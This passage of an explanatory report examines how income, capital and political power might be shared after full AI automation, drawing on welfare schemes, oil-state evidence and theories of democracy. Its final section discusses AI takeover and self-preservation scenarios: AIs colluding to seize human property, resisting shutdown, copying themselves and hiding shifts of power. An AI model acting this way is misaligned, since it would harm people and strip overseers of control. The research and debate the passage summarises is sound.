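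## How could the income be shared out, and how much would be enough?

Governments that raised enough revenue would still have to decide how much each person needs and in what form to provide it. World output in 2025 was about $180 trillion, or roughly $21,900 per person, which comes to $60 a day. These are international dollars at 2021 prices, which allow for the lower cost of living in poor countries, and the World Bank's poverty lines use the same unit. (FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* gives a lower figure for 2025, $118 trillion, because it uses market exchange rates.)

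### The cost of supporting everyone

Paying everyone in the world $3 a day ($1,095 a year), the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, would take 5% of output.

The table adds two higher standards, $8.30 and $28 a day. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day. The table uses $28 a day for a decent standard of living, which the World Bank's *Shared prosperity constitutes both income growth and inequality reduction* describes as a global prosperity standard.

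| Income per person per day | Share of output in 2025 | If output grows tenfold | If food and housing prices also rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 5% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| $8.30 | 14% | 1.4% | 7.6% |
| $28.00 | 47% | 4.7% | 26% |

The last column assumes that food and housing make up half of living costs and that other prices stay the same. In general, suppose a standard of living costs a share s of output today. If output grows n-fold and a fraction f of living costs rises just as fast, the share becomes:

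s × (f + (1 − f) / n)

If half of living costs rise in step with output (f is one half), the share of output needed for support never falls below half of today's share. If all living costs rose in step with output, growth would not make support any more affordable. But food and housing prices might rise more slowly than land rents, because land is only part of their cost. If land rents make up a fifth of living costs and rise with output, while other costs stay the same, the $28 standard takes 13% of output after tenfold growth.

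If governments worldwide collected taxes at the American rate of 25.6% of output, they could not pay everyone $28 a day now, even if they spent the revenue on nothing else. After tenfold growth, they could easily afford the payments if prices stayed the same, but would need all of their revenue if food and housing prices also rose tenfold.

These shares overstate how much income would be redistributed, because people who pay the tax also receive the payment. If a flat income tax of 47% funded the $28 standard today, a person with an average income would pay about $10,200 a year in tax and receive the same amount.

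Estimates of the energy and materials needed are also encouraging. Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all*, calculate that with efficient technology and planned public services, decent living standards for 8.5 billion people would take 30% of the resources and energy the world uses now. *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed* puts current use at about 2.5 times what decent living for all requires, or 1.5 times if inequality within each country stays as it is. So the world already uses enough energy and materials, but many people cannot afford their share. They could still go without if AI companies outbid them for energy.

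What counts as enough may also rise. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its extreme-poverty line from $2.15 to $3 a day, which added 125 million people to its count. Inflation accounts for only part of the increase (Our World in Data, 2025). If societies raised their minimum standard as fast as output grew, the cost of meeting it would never fall as a share of output.

### Who controls the capital?

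*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income. Suppose an AI firm makes $100 million in profit a year in a country of 10,000 people, and the country wants to share half of it equally. In an ordinary year, each person could get $5,000 under any of the schemes in the table, which run from least control to most.

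| Scheme | How people get the $5,000 | If the firm moves abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The firm's owners give it away | The owners can continue or stop |
| Universal basic income | The government taxes the firm and pays everyone cash | The government may lose the tax revenue |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government owns half the shares and pays out the dividends | The government still receives dividends |
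| Universal basic capital | Each person owns 0.005% of the firm | Each person still receives dividends |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Each person also controls some of the machines | Each person can also switch off their machines |

With a basic income, citizens influence firms only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A government with a wealth fund can also vote as a shareholder, and under universal basic capital citizens can cast those votes themselves. But Trammell and Ho note that control has more than one dimension. If the 10,000 citizens rarely voted their shares, a democratic government that voted half the shares as a block might give them more influence over the firm. Universal basic capital could also consist of non-voting shares.

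In the extreme case, each citizen would own some valuable equipment and have a kill switch, a device that let them direct the equipment, shut it down or even destroy it. People could then stop production as striking workers do, though they too would lose income and would need to act together to have much effect. Trammell and Ho include the idea to show how far control over capital could go. They admit that it might sound "cartoonish" and that doing it badly could put critical infrastructure at immense risk.

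Universal basic services do not fit neatly into this order, because they determine what people receive rather than who controls the machines. The government would provide essentials for free, including food and housing, which even the Nordic welfare states do not provide for everyone. This would protect people from rising prices. If rents doubled, $5,000 would pay for half as much housing, but someone with a right to a free flat would still have one. However, the government would have to cover the higher cost, and people would have less choice about how they live.

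Windfall clauses are voluntary commitments by AI companies to share exceptional profits. Suppose a company promises to give away half of any profit above $500 billion a year. It would owe nothing on a profit of $100 billion, but on a profit of $2.5 trillion it would owe $1 trillion, or about $120 for every person in the world. Citizens get no say in how the company uses its machines, so a windfall clause belongs near philanthropy in the order, though a binding contract would be more reliable than a gift.

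### Cash or capital?

People could use a basic income to buy shares, or even a family farm, if they wanted more control. Trammell and Ho compare the choice between giving people income and giving them capital to the debate about whether to give poor people cash or food stamps. Cash lets people decide for themselves, so a government needs a reason to give them capital instead.

One reason is that people might save too little or invest badly, perhaps because they are used to being able to support themselves by working. For the same reason, a government might stop people from selling their shares or borrowing against their future basic income. American law already prevents people from borrowing against their Social Security.

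Widespread ownership also protects people other than the owners. If a few people owned most of the capital in an economy of self-replicating drones, they could use it to gain undue political power. Each person who holds some capital makes this a little harder, but has no reason to consider the benefit to others when deciding how much to buy.

A government could also manage capital more cheaply. A large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers, and it can cast shareholder votes for millions of people who would struggle to coordinate.

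These reasons favour different schemes. Poor saving habits are a reason to restrict sales, and the advantages of size are a reason to have one big fund. But a government fund that owned half the economy would concentrate control, which widespread ownership is supposed to prevent.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend introducing wealth funds, windfall clauses and universal basic capital before wages lose their importance. They regard shares as insurance. If AI progress stalls, the shares earn modest returns, and if AI transforms the economy, returns are likely to rise just as revenue from taxing wages falls. The insurance is worth less to a government that waits until investors expect the boom, because share prices will already have risen.

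### Alaska and Norway

The Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state built up from oil revenue, pays residents a cash dividend every year. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, which is about 6% of the American poverty line and, according to Fortune (2025), the lowest since 2020. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) puts the total cost at $685.3 million, which implies about 685,000 recipients.

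Alaska's Permanent Fund could pay larger dividends. It held $83 billion, or about $121,000 per recipient, so spending 5% of it would have given each person about $6,000. But the fund also pays for 50–60% of state operations, and dividends compete with schools and healthcare for the money. Politics also seems to affect the amount, because since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) announced $1,200 for 2026, another election year, including $200 for energy costs.

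Norway's fund is much larger for the size of its population. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) reports a value of 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September. That is roughly $440,000 for each of Norway's approximately 5.6 million people at October exchange rates. At a return of 3% after inflation, the fund could pay everyone about $13,000 a year without shrinking. Norway instead uses the money for public services, which Trammell and Ho consider closer to universal basic services.

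A fund like this also exposes people to financial markets. At the end of 2025, shares made up 71.3% of its investments, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. In the third quarter of 2026, its value fell by 670 billion kroner, or about 120,000 kroner per person. The investments themselves lost only 0.5%, which Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026) attributes to higher interest rates. People without wages would need payments that did not follow every swing in the market.

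Neither fund has had to replace wages, and each serves a population small enough to live partly on the profits of companies elsewhere. The whole world could not copy Norway at today's level of wealth, because giving everyone $440,000 in investments would take about 30 times the world's annual output at market exchange rates.

### Cash-transfer trials

One of the largest trials of basic income is in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly has given money to more than 20,000 people in 195 villages. Some received a lump sum, some received about 75 cents a day for two years, and some were promised the same daily amount for twelve years. Two years into the trial, recipients were not working less overall, but many had moved from paid jobs into businesses of their own. In the United States, the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. These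 recipients worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month.

Both results help to answer the common objection that free money makes people stop working, though that would matter much less after full automation. The new businesses in Kenya are a poor guide to a world without wages, since machines might undersell them. Both trials were also small compared with the national economy, so they cannot show what would happen to rents if everyone received the money. The payments came from outside donors, so neither trial tested whether a country could raise the money itself.

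### Investment accounts for American children

In July 2026, the United States launched Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. The Office of Representative Taylor says that children born from 2025 to 2028 can receive $1,000 from the government. Up to 25 million older children may receive $250 if they live in areas with a median family income of $150,000 or less. Account holders gain full control of the money at 18.

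Trump Accounts are a small version of universal basic capital, but they are not yet universal. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that more than 6 million children had signed up, of whom 1.4 million qualified for the $1,000. The country has about 73.1 million children, and *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* (InvestmentNews, 2026) describes experts' concern that poorer families are falling behind. *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says* (Gore, 2026) quotes the Treasury secretary's figure that 86% of participants come from families earning less than $200,000 a year. Most American families earn less than that, so the figure does little to show whether poorer families are keeping up.

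How much $1,000 would help depends almost entirely on returns. The table shows what it would be worth after 18 years with no further deposits, ignoring tax and inflation.

| Yearly return | Value at age 18 | Yearly income from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,400 | $120 |
| 20% | $26,600 | $5,300 |
| 50% | $1.48 million | $739,000 |

At a 5% return, the account would cover less than three days of living at the American poverty line each year. At 50%, it would make the child rich, unless the price of food and housing rose nearly as fast. But a child born in 2026 could not use the money until 2044, and adults get nothing. If wages collapsed in the 2030s, the parents would need other support. An 18-year-old could also spend everything at once. Limits on selling shares are meant to prevent this.

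A public fund could start helping adults sooner. Senator Sanders's proposed tax would put half the stock of the biggest AI companies into such a fund. If those companies were worth $5 trillion, the fund would hold about $7,400 per American, and a 5% payout would give each person about $370 a year. Like the children's accounts, the fund would pay enough to live on only if its value grew enormously.

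### People in countries that own little AI

Alaska pays only its residents, and a child needs a Social Security number to have a Trump Account. National schemes with similar limits would do nothing for most of the world's poor. In 2026, 811 million people live on less than $3 a day, and the World Bank expects 87% of the extremely poor in 2030 to live in Sub-Saharan Africa, in fragile or conflict-affected places, or both. Nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, what the Bank calls human capital, which is mainly their ability to work. If full automation made that ability worth little, they would have almost nothing to sell, and their governments would have few AI companies to tax.

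Supporting them would cost little for the world as a whole. Paying each of the 811 million $1,095 a year ($3 a day), as if they had no other income, would take about 0.5% of world output. Paying $8.30 a day to all 3.7 billion people who now live on less would take about 6%. If world output grew tenfold and prices stayed the same, that share would fall to about 0.6%.

Recent experience gives little reason to expect donors to pay this voluntarily. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* reports that aid grants for reducing poverty fell by 8.7% between 2023 and 2024, back to their 2015 level. World output grew by about 31% between 2015 and 2024, so the grants shrank considerably as a share of it. Donors might give more easily if output grew tenfold, but they would also have their own citizens to support.

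Donors could instead give poor people capital in advance. At a 5% return, each person would need $21,900 to live on $3 a day. Giving that much to each of the 811 million people would cost about a tenth of one year's world output. At a 50% return, providing the same income would cost about a hundredth. Once recipients owned shares, their income would no longer depend on donors renewing a grant every year. Shareholders also receive dividends no matter where a company operates, which matters most to people in countries without AI companies of their own.

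A national fund that held the shares for a country at war could end up paying for weapons or enriching whoever controlled the government. Shares in individual accounts abroad would be harder for local rulers to take, but their owners would depend on foreign courts and governments to protect them. Trammell advises poor countries to buy shares in the global economy now. This would give them assets of their own, but people who live on $3 a day can save very little.

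A windfall clause could cover people in any country, because a company can choose to share its profits worldwide. If the company in the earlier example gave its $1 trillion only to the 811 million poorest people, each would receive about $1,230 a year, enough to cross the extreme-poverty line. But the company would owe nothing until its profits passed $500 billion, so people who lost their wages before then would need something else to live on.

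## Would governments keep supporting people whose work they no longer need?

Basic incomes, public funds and shareholdings all depend on governments continuing to pay or protect them. Over the past two centuries, governments of industrial countries had practical reasons to look after ordinary people, whom they needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Full automation could remove those reasons even while people still own the machines (case B). Pessimists expect support for people to fade as a result, and perhaps democracy as well. Most states of the past five thousand years were dictatorships, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred years.

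### Why owners let workers vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson trace the spread of voting rights to a problem of trust between a rich elite and a poor majority. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) summarises Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the poor can revolt but have a good chance of winning only in some years.

Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which owners receive 60 and workers 40. In a year of unrest, workers could overthrow the owners and have 60 a year from then on, after allowing for the damage. The owners offer them an extra 30 not to revolt. But such unrest comes only one year in ten, and the owners have no reason to pay in the other nine. The offer therefore adds an average of only 3 a year, leaving workers with 43, so they do better by revolting. The owners could instead give workers the vote, which workers trust more than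 a promise because it is hard to take away. Workers could then pass a permanent transfer of 25 a year, which would give them 65 and no reason to revolt. The owners would keep 35 instead of losing everything.

Acemoglu and Robinson also suggest that industry made owners less afraid of voters. Poor farmers wanted to divide up large estates, but dividing up a car factory would ruin it. Its owner can also threaten to build the next one abroad. Employers benefited from public schools too, because they needed educated workers. Meanwhile, crowded cities and mass armies made unrest more dangerous to rulers.

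### What full automation would change

In the same country, ending elections would save the owners 25 a year, but strikes and riots might cost them 30, so they leave elections alone. Now suppose full automation raises output to 1,000, all of which goes to the owners. Nobody can strike, and robot police keep order at a cost of 5. If voters want only the 65 they lived on before, the owners would gain 60 a year by ending elections, or 6% of output. If voters want half of everything, the owners would gain 495. (The example leaves out conscience, habit and the risk that a coup fails.)

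Competition between countries could also discourage governments from supporting people, according to Rudolf Laine's essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, which Scott Alexander summarises in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. A powerful country needs a strong economy, which has so far required educated people with some freedom. Those people then demand democracy and a share of the wealth. With cheap AI labour, a country can be powerful without them, and supporting them can even hold it back. Suppose machines earn 50% a year in two rival countries with equally large economies. One country reinvests the whole return, while the other spends a tenth of it on its people and reinvests the rest. After 20 years, the first economy is almost twice as large as the second.

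Laine and Luke Drago developed the argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays that compares AI to oil. They argue that powerful organisations care about people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' power. Rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil, gain little tax revenue from educating their citizens. A state that lived on AI income would gain even less. Laine and Drago think this also undermines the hope that a preference for human workers will keep people employed. Parents may want human teachers, but governments would have less incentive to fund schools.

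*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the people who work for the state. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. AI could remove this check without anybody planning it, as governments adopt it to save money and armies adopt it to keep up with rivals. Redistribution could add to the problem, because citizens would then depend on the government for income instead of the government depending on them for taxes.

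Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Comfortable people without influence still pass the income test, but they could do little if the payments stopped. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress.

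### What oil income has done to democracy

Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments have income that does not depend on most citizens' work. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a "nontrivial" negative association between oil and democracy, which varied considerably between regions and institutions. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a review, found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption.

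But oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways besides oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo object that earlier researchers studied short periods and could have mistaken lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. They instead followed changes within each country, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy or made transitions to it less complete.

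Andersen and Ross re-examined this result in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and argued that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of oil income that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, the political effect of AI income may depend on whether governments or private owners receive it.

Other researchers have studied what happens when oil income changes. *Declining oil production leads to more democratic governments* examines 36 countries that were past their peak year of production. Their democracy scores were flat on average in the ten years before the peak and rose over the following twenty. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, compared countries that had made large oil discoveries with estimates of how they would have developed without them. Democracy scores were 8% lower on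 average, but India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change.

These estimates are uncertain, and an 8% lower score does not mean a country stopped being a democracy. Lall (2016) notes that researchers in this debate have paid surprisingly little attention to missing data. Missing data could distort the results if secretive governments publish less. Still, there is better evidence that oil helps dictators survive than that it destroys established democracies.

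Dictators with similar oil income can also treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog find that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would help people after full automation, because surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless.

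Norway got rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it had been a stable one since independence in 1905, with little corruption and a well-functioning legal system, before anyone discovered its oil. Oil provides about 30% of its government revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for other governments to start relying on AI companies for revenue as these two rely on oil. Such a shift would show that a government needed workers' taxes less, but Norway's record suggests that people need not suffer as a result.

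The comparison with oil may also understate the danger from AI. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace. They have a reason to educate people before the oil runs out, but AI does not run out. The studies therefore test what happens when a government needs its citizens' taxes less, but they can't show what would happen if it no longer needed people at all.

### Would voters keep the money coming?

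Trammell and Ho think the pessimistic argument may be too fatalistic. They point out that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour employers do not value highly, including elderly, disabled and destitute people. Support for the elderly is not very strong evidence, because they are a large group of voters and most workers expect to grow old themselves. Disabled and destitute people have less political power, so support for them is more encouraging. But the voters who approve these transfers include many people whose work the economy needs, and no country has yet experienced almost everyone living on transfers or capital.

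Voters would also have less reason to worry that transfers discourage work. Alexander argues that voters who now oppose wealth taxes for the sake of economic growth might change their minds when faced with "immortal unemployed plutocrats". He thinks they would probably tax large fortunes, but only if the government stays democratic.

The rich might also resist less. *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021) argues that extra money matters less to people as they get richer, so they become more willing to tolerate taxes and democracy. In the earlier example, the 65 units that people lived on before automation would be only 6.5% of output afterwards. But Boix also expects greater inequality to lead voters to demand more redistribution and to make the rich less willing to accept elections. Growth therefore makes a modest income for everyone easier to defend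 than an equal share of the wealth.

He adds that owners accept democracy more readily when they can move their assets abroad. This may protect elections, but it does little for people who depend on transfers, because owners can avoid paying for those transfers.

Trammell and Ho also describe how the wealthy could keep transfers going by policing one another. When one rich citizen cheats on taxes today, the others in effect help punish him, because their taxes pay for the courts. Suppose 100 owners each owe 10 units a year, and the courts impose a fine of 40 units on any owner who cheats. No owner gains by cheating alone. But if all 100 could agree to abolish the tax, each would save 10 units, and none would want to enforce the fine. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could upset this arrangement. Voters can keep it in place by refusing to let the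 owners rewrite the law.

Goldstein and Salib make the most detailed case for trusting voters. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis. Democracies instead built welfare states, in ways nobody could have predicted in detail. If AI displaced most workers, the people who needed support to survive would be a majority, and they would have good reason to vote for it.

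Goldstein and Salib also draw on selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by how many supporters they need to stay in power. Suppose a country has a million residents and its leader has $100 million to spend. A dictator who needs only 100 generals can give each of them $1 million. An elected leader who needs half a million voters could give each of them only $200, and would do better to build clinics worth $300 to every resident. The elected leader has this incentive even if no residents work. But the theory assumes that the leader still needs those voters, and the pessimists doubt that leaders would keep needing them.

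Goldstein and Salib reply to Kulveit and colleagues that a state that taxes AI would not be a rentier state. The economist Hazem Beblawi defines a rentier state as one that lives mainly on income from abroad, which only a few people help to collect. A state that taxed domestic AI, they argue, would depend on the citizens who owned the AI, because those citizens could refuse to pay or shut down production. Redistribution would also let more people buy AI and gain the same leverage.

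Until that happens, though, citizens who own nothing have nothing to withhold and can rely only on their votes. Goldstein and Salib think votes could be enough even if one company owned all the AI, because the majority could expropriate or heavily regulate it. They also doubt that the threat of revolt will disappear, because new technology might give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, and poor AI agents with goals of their own might demand redistribution too. But a welfare state that depended on either threat would be dangerous for everyone.

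Voters may not demand transfers even when they would benefit from them. *What is Work For?* (2026) examines why people with a financial interest in redistribution often vote for right-wing populists, and considers what they value about work besides the pay. Such voters might prefer a party that promises to bring back jobs. They would probably care more about transfers if they were going hungry, but by then they might have less power to get them.

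Goldstein and Salib accept that democracies would need new rules, perhaps radically new ones. If every AI system had a vote, for example, anyone with enough compute could create millions of voters and buy an election. They suggest denying the vote to AI systems that only serve a particular human and capping the share of votes that other AI systems can cast.

### How AI companies could gain power over governments

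Elections could also lose much of their power without a coup. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how this might happen, though he regards it as an unlikely worst case. In his account, competition between the United States and China leads governments to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to speed up development, and then to bring them into partnership with the security services. With cheap, government-backed finance, the companies buy up energy suppliers, chipmakers and land. Other firms dismiss their staff and reorganise around AI, which makes it hard for them to switch back. A few AI companies can then raise their prices and take much of those firms' profits.

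Income tax revenue falls just as more people need support. To replace that revenue, the government has to reach an agreement with the AI companies over taxes on corporations and capital, which gives the companies influence over what the government funds. The companies can also punish opponents by denying them access to the best AI or secretly giving them a worse version.

Goldstein and Salib think a democracy could easily expropriate a dominant AI company. Carvalho, by contrast, expects AI companies to be able to launch the equivalent of a national strike. The outcome might depend on whether the government could run the AI systems without the company's cooperation.

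If AI is cheap enough for anyone to run, power would be less concentrated in a few companies. But Carvalho argues that even then, the wealthy would no longer need workers. Feudal lords, by contrast, needed peasants to grow their food. Suppose a family owns a car factory and employs cooks and gardeners. The government can now tax the factory's profits, the family's spending and the workers' wages. The family could instead use the factory to make robots that grow its food and do its housework. The government would then have few sales or wages to tax, and the family would have little material interest in whether other people were healthy or educated.

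A government could still tax the family's land and robots if it had the political will and the means to enforce the tax. Carvalho worries that it would lack the will, because AI could suppress protest or distract people with virtual worlds. He cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases helped quell the unrest.

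### Safeguards before and after work loses its value

People's bargaining power might peak shortly before full automation. In the orchard economy, pickers earned the most when AI could do everything except pick. A strike at that point would have stopped production, but it would have had little effect once AI could pick too. Workers could demand lasting safeguards while they still had that power, though high wages might make the safeguards seem unnecessary.

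| Safeguard | While the economy needs workers | After it no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| Elections and courts | Workers can strike to defend them | They depend on law, habit and whoever controls the police and army |
| Shared ownership | Governments can buy shares with taxes on wages | Owners have to give up some of what they hold |
| Competition policy | Regulators can block mergers before companies become dominant | The government may depend on the companies it regulates |
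| Rules on whom AI systems obey | Governments can require changes | Whoever already controls the systems may have to agree |

Carvalho wants governments to act before AI companies have too much power to protect. He wants competition regulators to look at how much of the economy each person or company controls, as well as market shares. An investor could control companies worth more than the investment by buying 51% of one company, having it buy 51% of several others, and having each of those do the same. In his example, an investor who puts in $90 billion ends up controlling companies worth $300 billion. He also suggests choosing some legislators by lot, because they would have no election campaigns for AI companies to fund. He wants democracies outside the United States to develop their own AI.

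Alexander suggests concentrating on keeping the government democratic rather than on passing a wealth tax. He thinks a wealth tax has little chance of passing now, but that a democratic government would naturally adopt one once AI did all the work. One of his ideas is for the White House to ask AI companies to make their systems obey the government instead of the company when the two conflict. This would protect people only if the government remained answerable to voters, since a would-be dictator would want the same rule.

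Waiting to share wealth also has risks. *Resolving the automation paradox*, which predicts that automation will raise wages for now, warns that democratic governments could become unstable if workers own little of the capital. Trammell and Ho expect that fewer ways to give people control of capital may remain politically feasible over time. Early ownership can strengthen democratic institutions but not replace them, because people who owned shares would still need a government that protected small shareholders.

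Oil-rich countries provide some evidence that it helps to build strong institutions early. Norway, India and Colombia were already democratic when their oil income grew, though three countries are a small sample. Boix expects AI to threaten democracy most in poorer countries with weak democratic institutions. After the Second World War, 75% of countries in the richest fifth were democracies, compared with 9% in the poorest two-fifths.

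Late action could still help. Oman's rulers built a welfare state without first creating a democracy. But Drago and Laine warn that a government that makes concessions to avoid a revolt can return to repression. Its people would face the same problem as the workers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, who could not trust the owners to keep paying once the unrest had passed.

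## Would law and property hold against AI stronger than any government?

Votes, courts and strikes give people some power over human owners, and over AI systems that a government can still compel. In case D, no government can compel the AI systems, so a share certificate or title deed has value only as far as those systems choose to honour it. Some economists and legal scholars think that AI systems would have selfish reasons to honour human property even if they cared nothing for people. Their critics think those reasons would disappear once people had nothing to offer in return.

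### Choosing a country to retire to

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Robin Hanson argues that good law matters more than whether robots are weak or share our values. When he asked his law and economics students that year what sort of robots they would like to live with, most wanted weak ones that were stupid, short-lived, easy to kill and without values of their own. At a workshop around the same time, about two dozen experts mostly agreed that the important thing was to give robots the right values.

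Hanson compares the problem to choosing a new country. Emigrants would want cheap goods, demand for their skills and little danger of robbery. Few would look for a place where everyone was sickly and slow, or choose one by reading surveys of its people's values. Hanson thinks that once robots are far more capable than people, people will be like retirees, who don't need demand for their skills and mostly need neighbours law-abiding enough to respect their property. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, he expects human savings to buy a "comfortable if not central" place in a very rich world.

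However, retirees need savings. Even if robots respected every title deed, they would still let tenant farmers starve, because tenants don't own the land they farm. The argument also needs a reason why robots would not agree to keep the law among themselves and drop it for people.

### What stops a majority from robbing a minority?

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on LessWrong, looks for a reason law might hold against AI stronger than any government. It treats law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack, so that any gang of robbers faces everyone else. The promise fails only if those who hold most of the power abandon it together. Organising that is dangerous because any recruit might report the plot, and a bigger plot is harder to hide. Success is dangerous too, because a coalition that has robbed one minority can more easily rob another, which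 may include some of the first robbers.

A simple calculation shows how strong this second deterrent could be. Suppose people own a fraction h of all wealth, and the AIs that own the rest seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each AI's wealth is then multiplied by 1 / (1 − h). Let p be the added chance that an AI later loses everything because the first robbery made others easier. An AI that wants the highest average wealth should join only if:

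(1 − p) / (1 − h) > 1, which means p < h

A small human share of wealth is easier to protect than a large one. If people own 30% of all wealth, AIs gain by robbing them unless doing so raises each AI's own risk of ruin by at least 30 percentage points. If people own 1%, an added risk of one percentage point is enough to deter robbery.

*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar case for a social contract between people and AI systems, in which each AI would own its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the compute it needs to exist. AIs would stay loyal to the contract partly because it protected them from each other.

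The deterrent depends on there being many independent AIs. An AI with more power than everyone else combined doesn't need a coalition, and three AIs that together hold most of the power could reach an agreement far more easily than three million could. The deterrent also depends on uncertainty, because an AI that could foresee staying among the strongest would have little to fear from a precedent.

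A clear line between people and AIs would also be dangerous because, if every AI expects the robbery to stop at humans, p is close to zero and even a tiny human share is worth taking. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore recommends blurring the line, with a wide range of robots and human-machine combinations, trade and friendships between the groups, and one law for all.

Human majorities may also leave minorities alone partly out of sympathy, which AIs might not have. The essay suggests studying how societies treat people with whom the majority has little sympathy, such as criminals and hated minorities. Its author thinks such people usually fare much better than they would without law, but admits to not having researched this extensively.

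### Contracts and property for AI systems

Today the law treats an AI system as its developer's property. The company can retrain it or switch it off, and the state will help if the system resists. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this pushes people and AIs with different goals towards war. They illustrate the problem with these payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
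|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 against an attacker, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 in peace.

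Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. An AI could then invent a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce deals of this size, and each one leaves both sides better off. Property would also give AIs something to lose, so a fine could deter them. A legal right not to be switched off would do little to help, because people would give something up and get nothing in return, and AIs would expect them to withdraw the right as soon as they safely could. A treaty not to fight would be no better, since no court would be left to punish a side that broke it and won.

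In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, so peace becomes the better strategy. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In all these cases, though, each side had something the other wanted, and neither was as far ahead as a superintelligence would be.

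The model also leaves out two things that could reverse its result, the first of which is impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that peace needed more trades. But if each trade counts for only a fraction d of the one before, even endless trade is worth no more than 3 / (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. An AI that trades once a day would have to value next year at least about 80% as much as this year, and one that trades once a year would have to value it more than 99.94% as much. Bigger trades would lower these thresholds.

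The model also leaves out what the winner does with its winnings. An attacker collects 5,000 once and the game ends. If the land and power plants it seized kept producing 5 a round, while trade with their former owners would have brought 3, trading would never earn as much as attacking, however long it lasted.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if people have nothing left to offer. They expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for a long time, but only if people do not use up whatever resource AIs are short of. Their example is an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it gains by paying people to maintain its servers, because people do not need chips to live. But if it is short of energy, it does better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

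They are mainly concerned with AIs of moderate power, which could hurt people but might lose a war. Systems that could reliably overpower humanity may neither need people nor have reason to fear them. The scheme is therefore mostly a proposal for case C, or for the period before case D, when an AI still has reason to bargain.

Some of its details also conflict with the advice to blur the line between people and AIs. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their affairs private, because each could shift power quickly or hide such a shift. These precautions are sensible while governments can enforce them, but they also divide the population into two legal classes, and AIs could later use that division to decide where to stop protecting one another. Copying also matters for the precedent argument, because Salib and Goldstein would treat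 millions of copies as one decision-maker if they share the same goals and can coordinate. Such a group would have no internal rivals to fear.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes letting people shut down or restrain a dangerous AI, but only after a fair legal process, in the hope that AIs would accept a system they could trust. According to the paper, success depends entirely on people accepting the burden and on AIs accepting limits on their freedom. An AI strong enough to disable the switch could reject those limits.

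### Punishment, rivals and payment in advance

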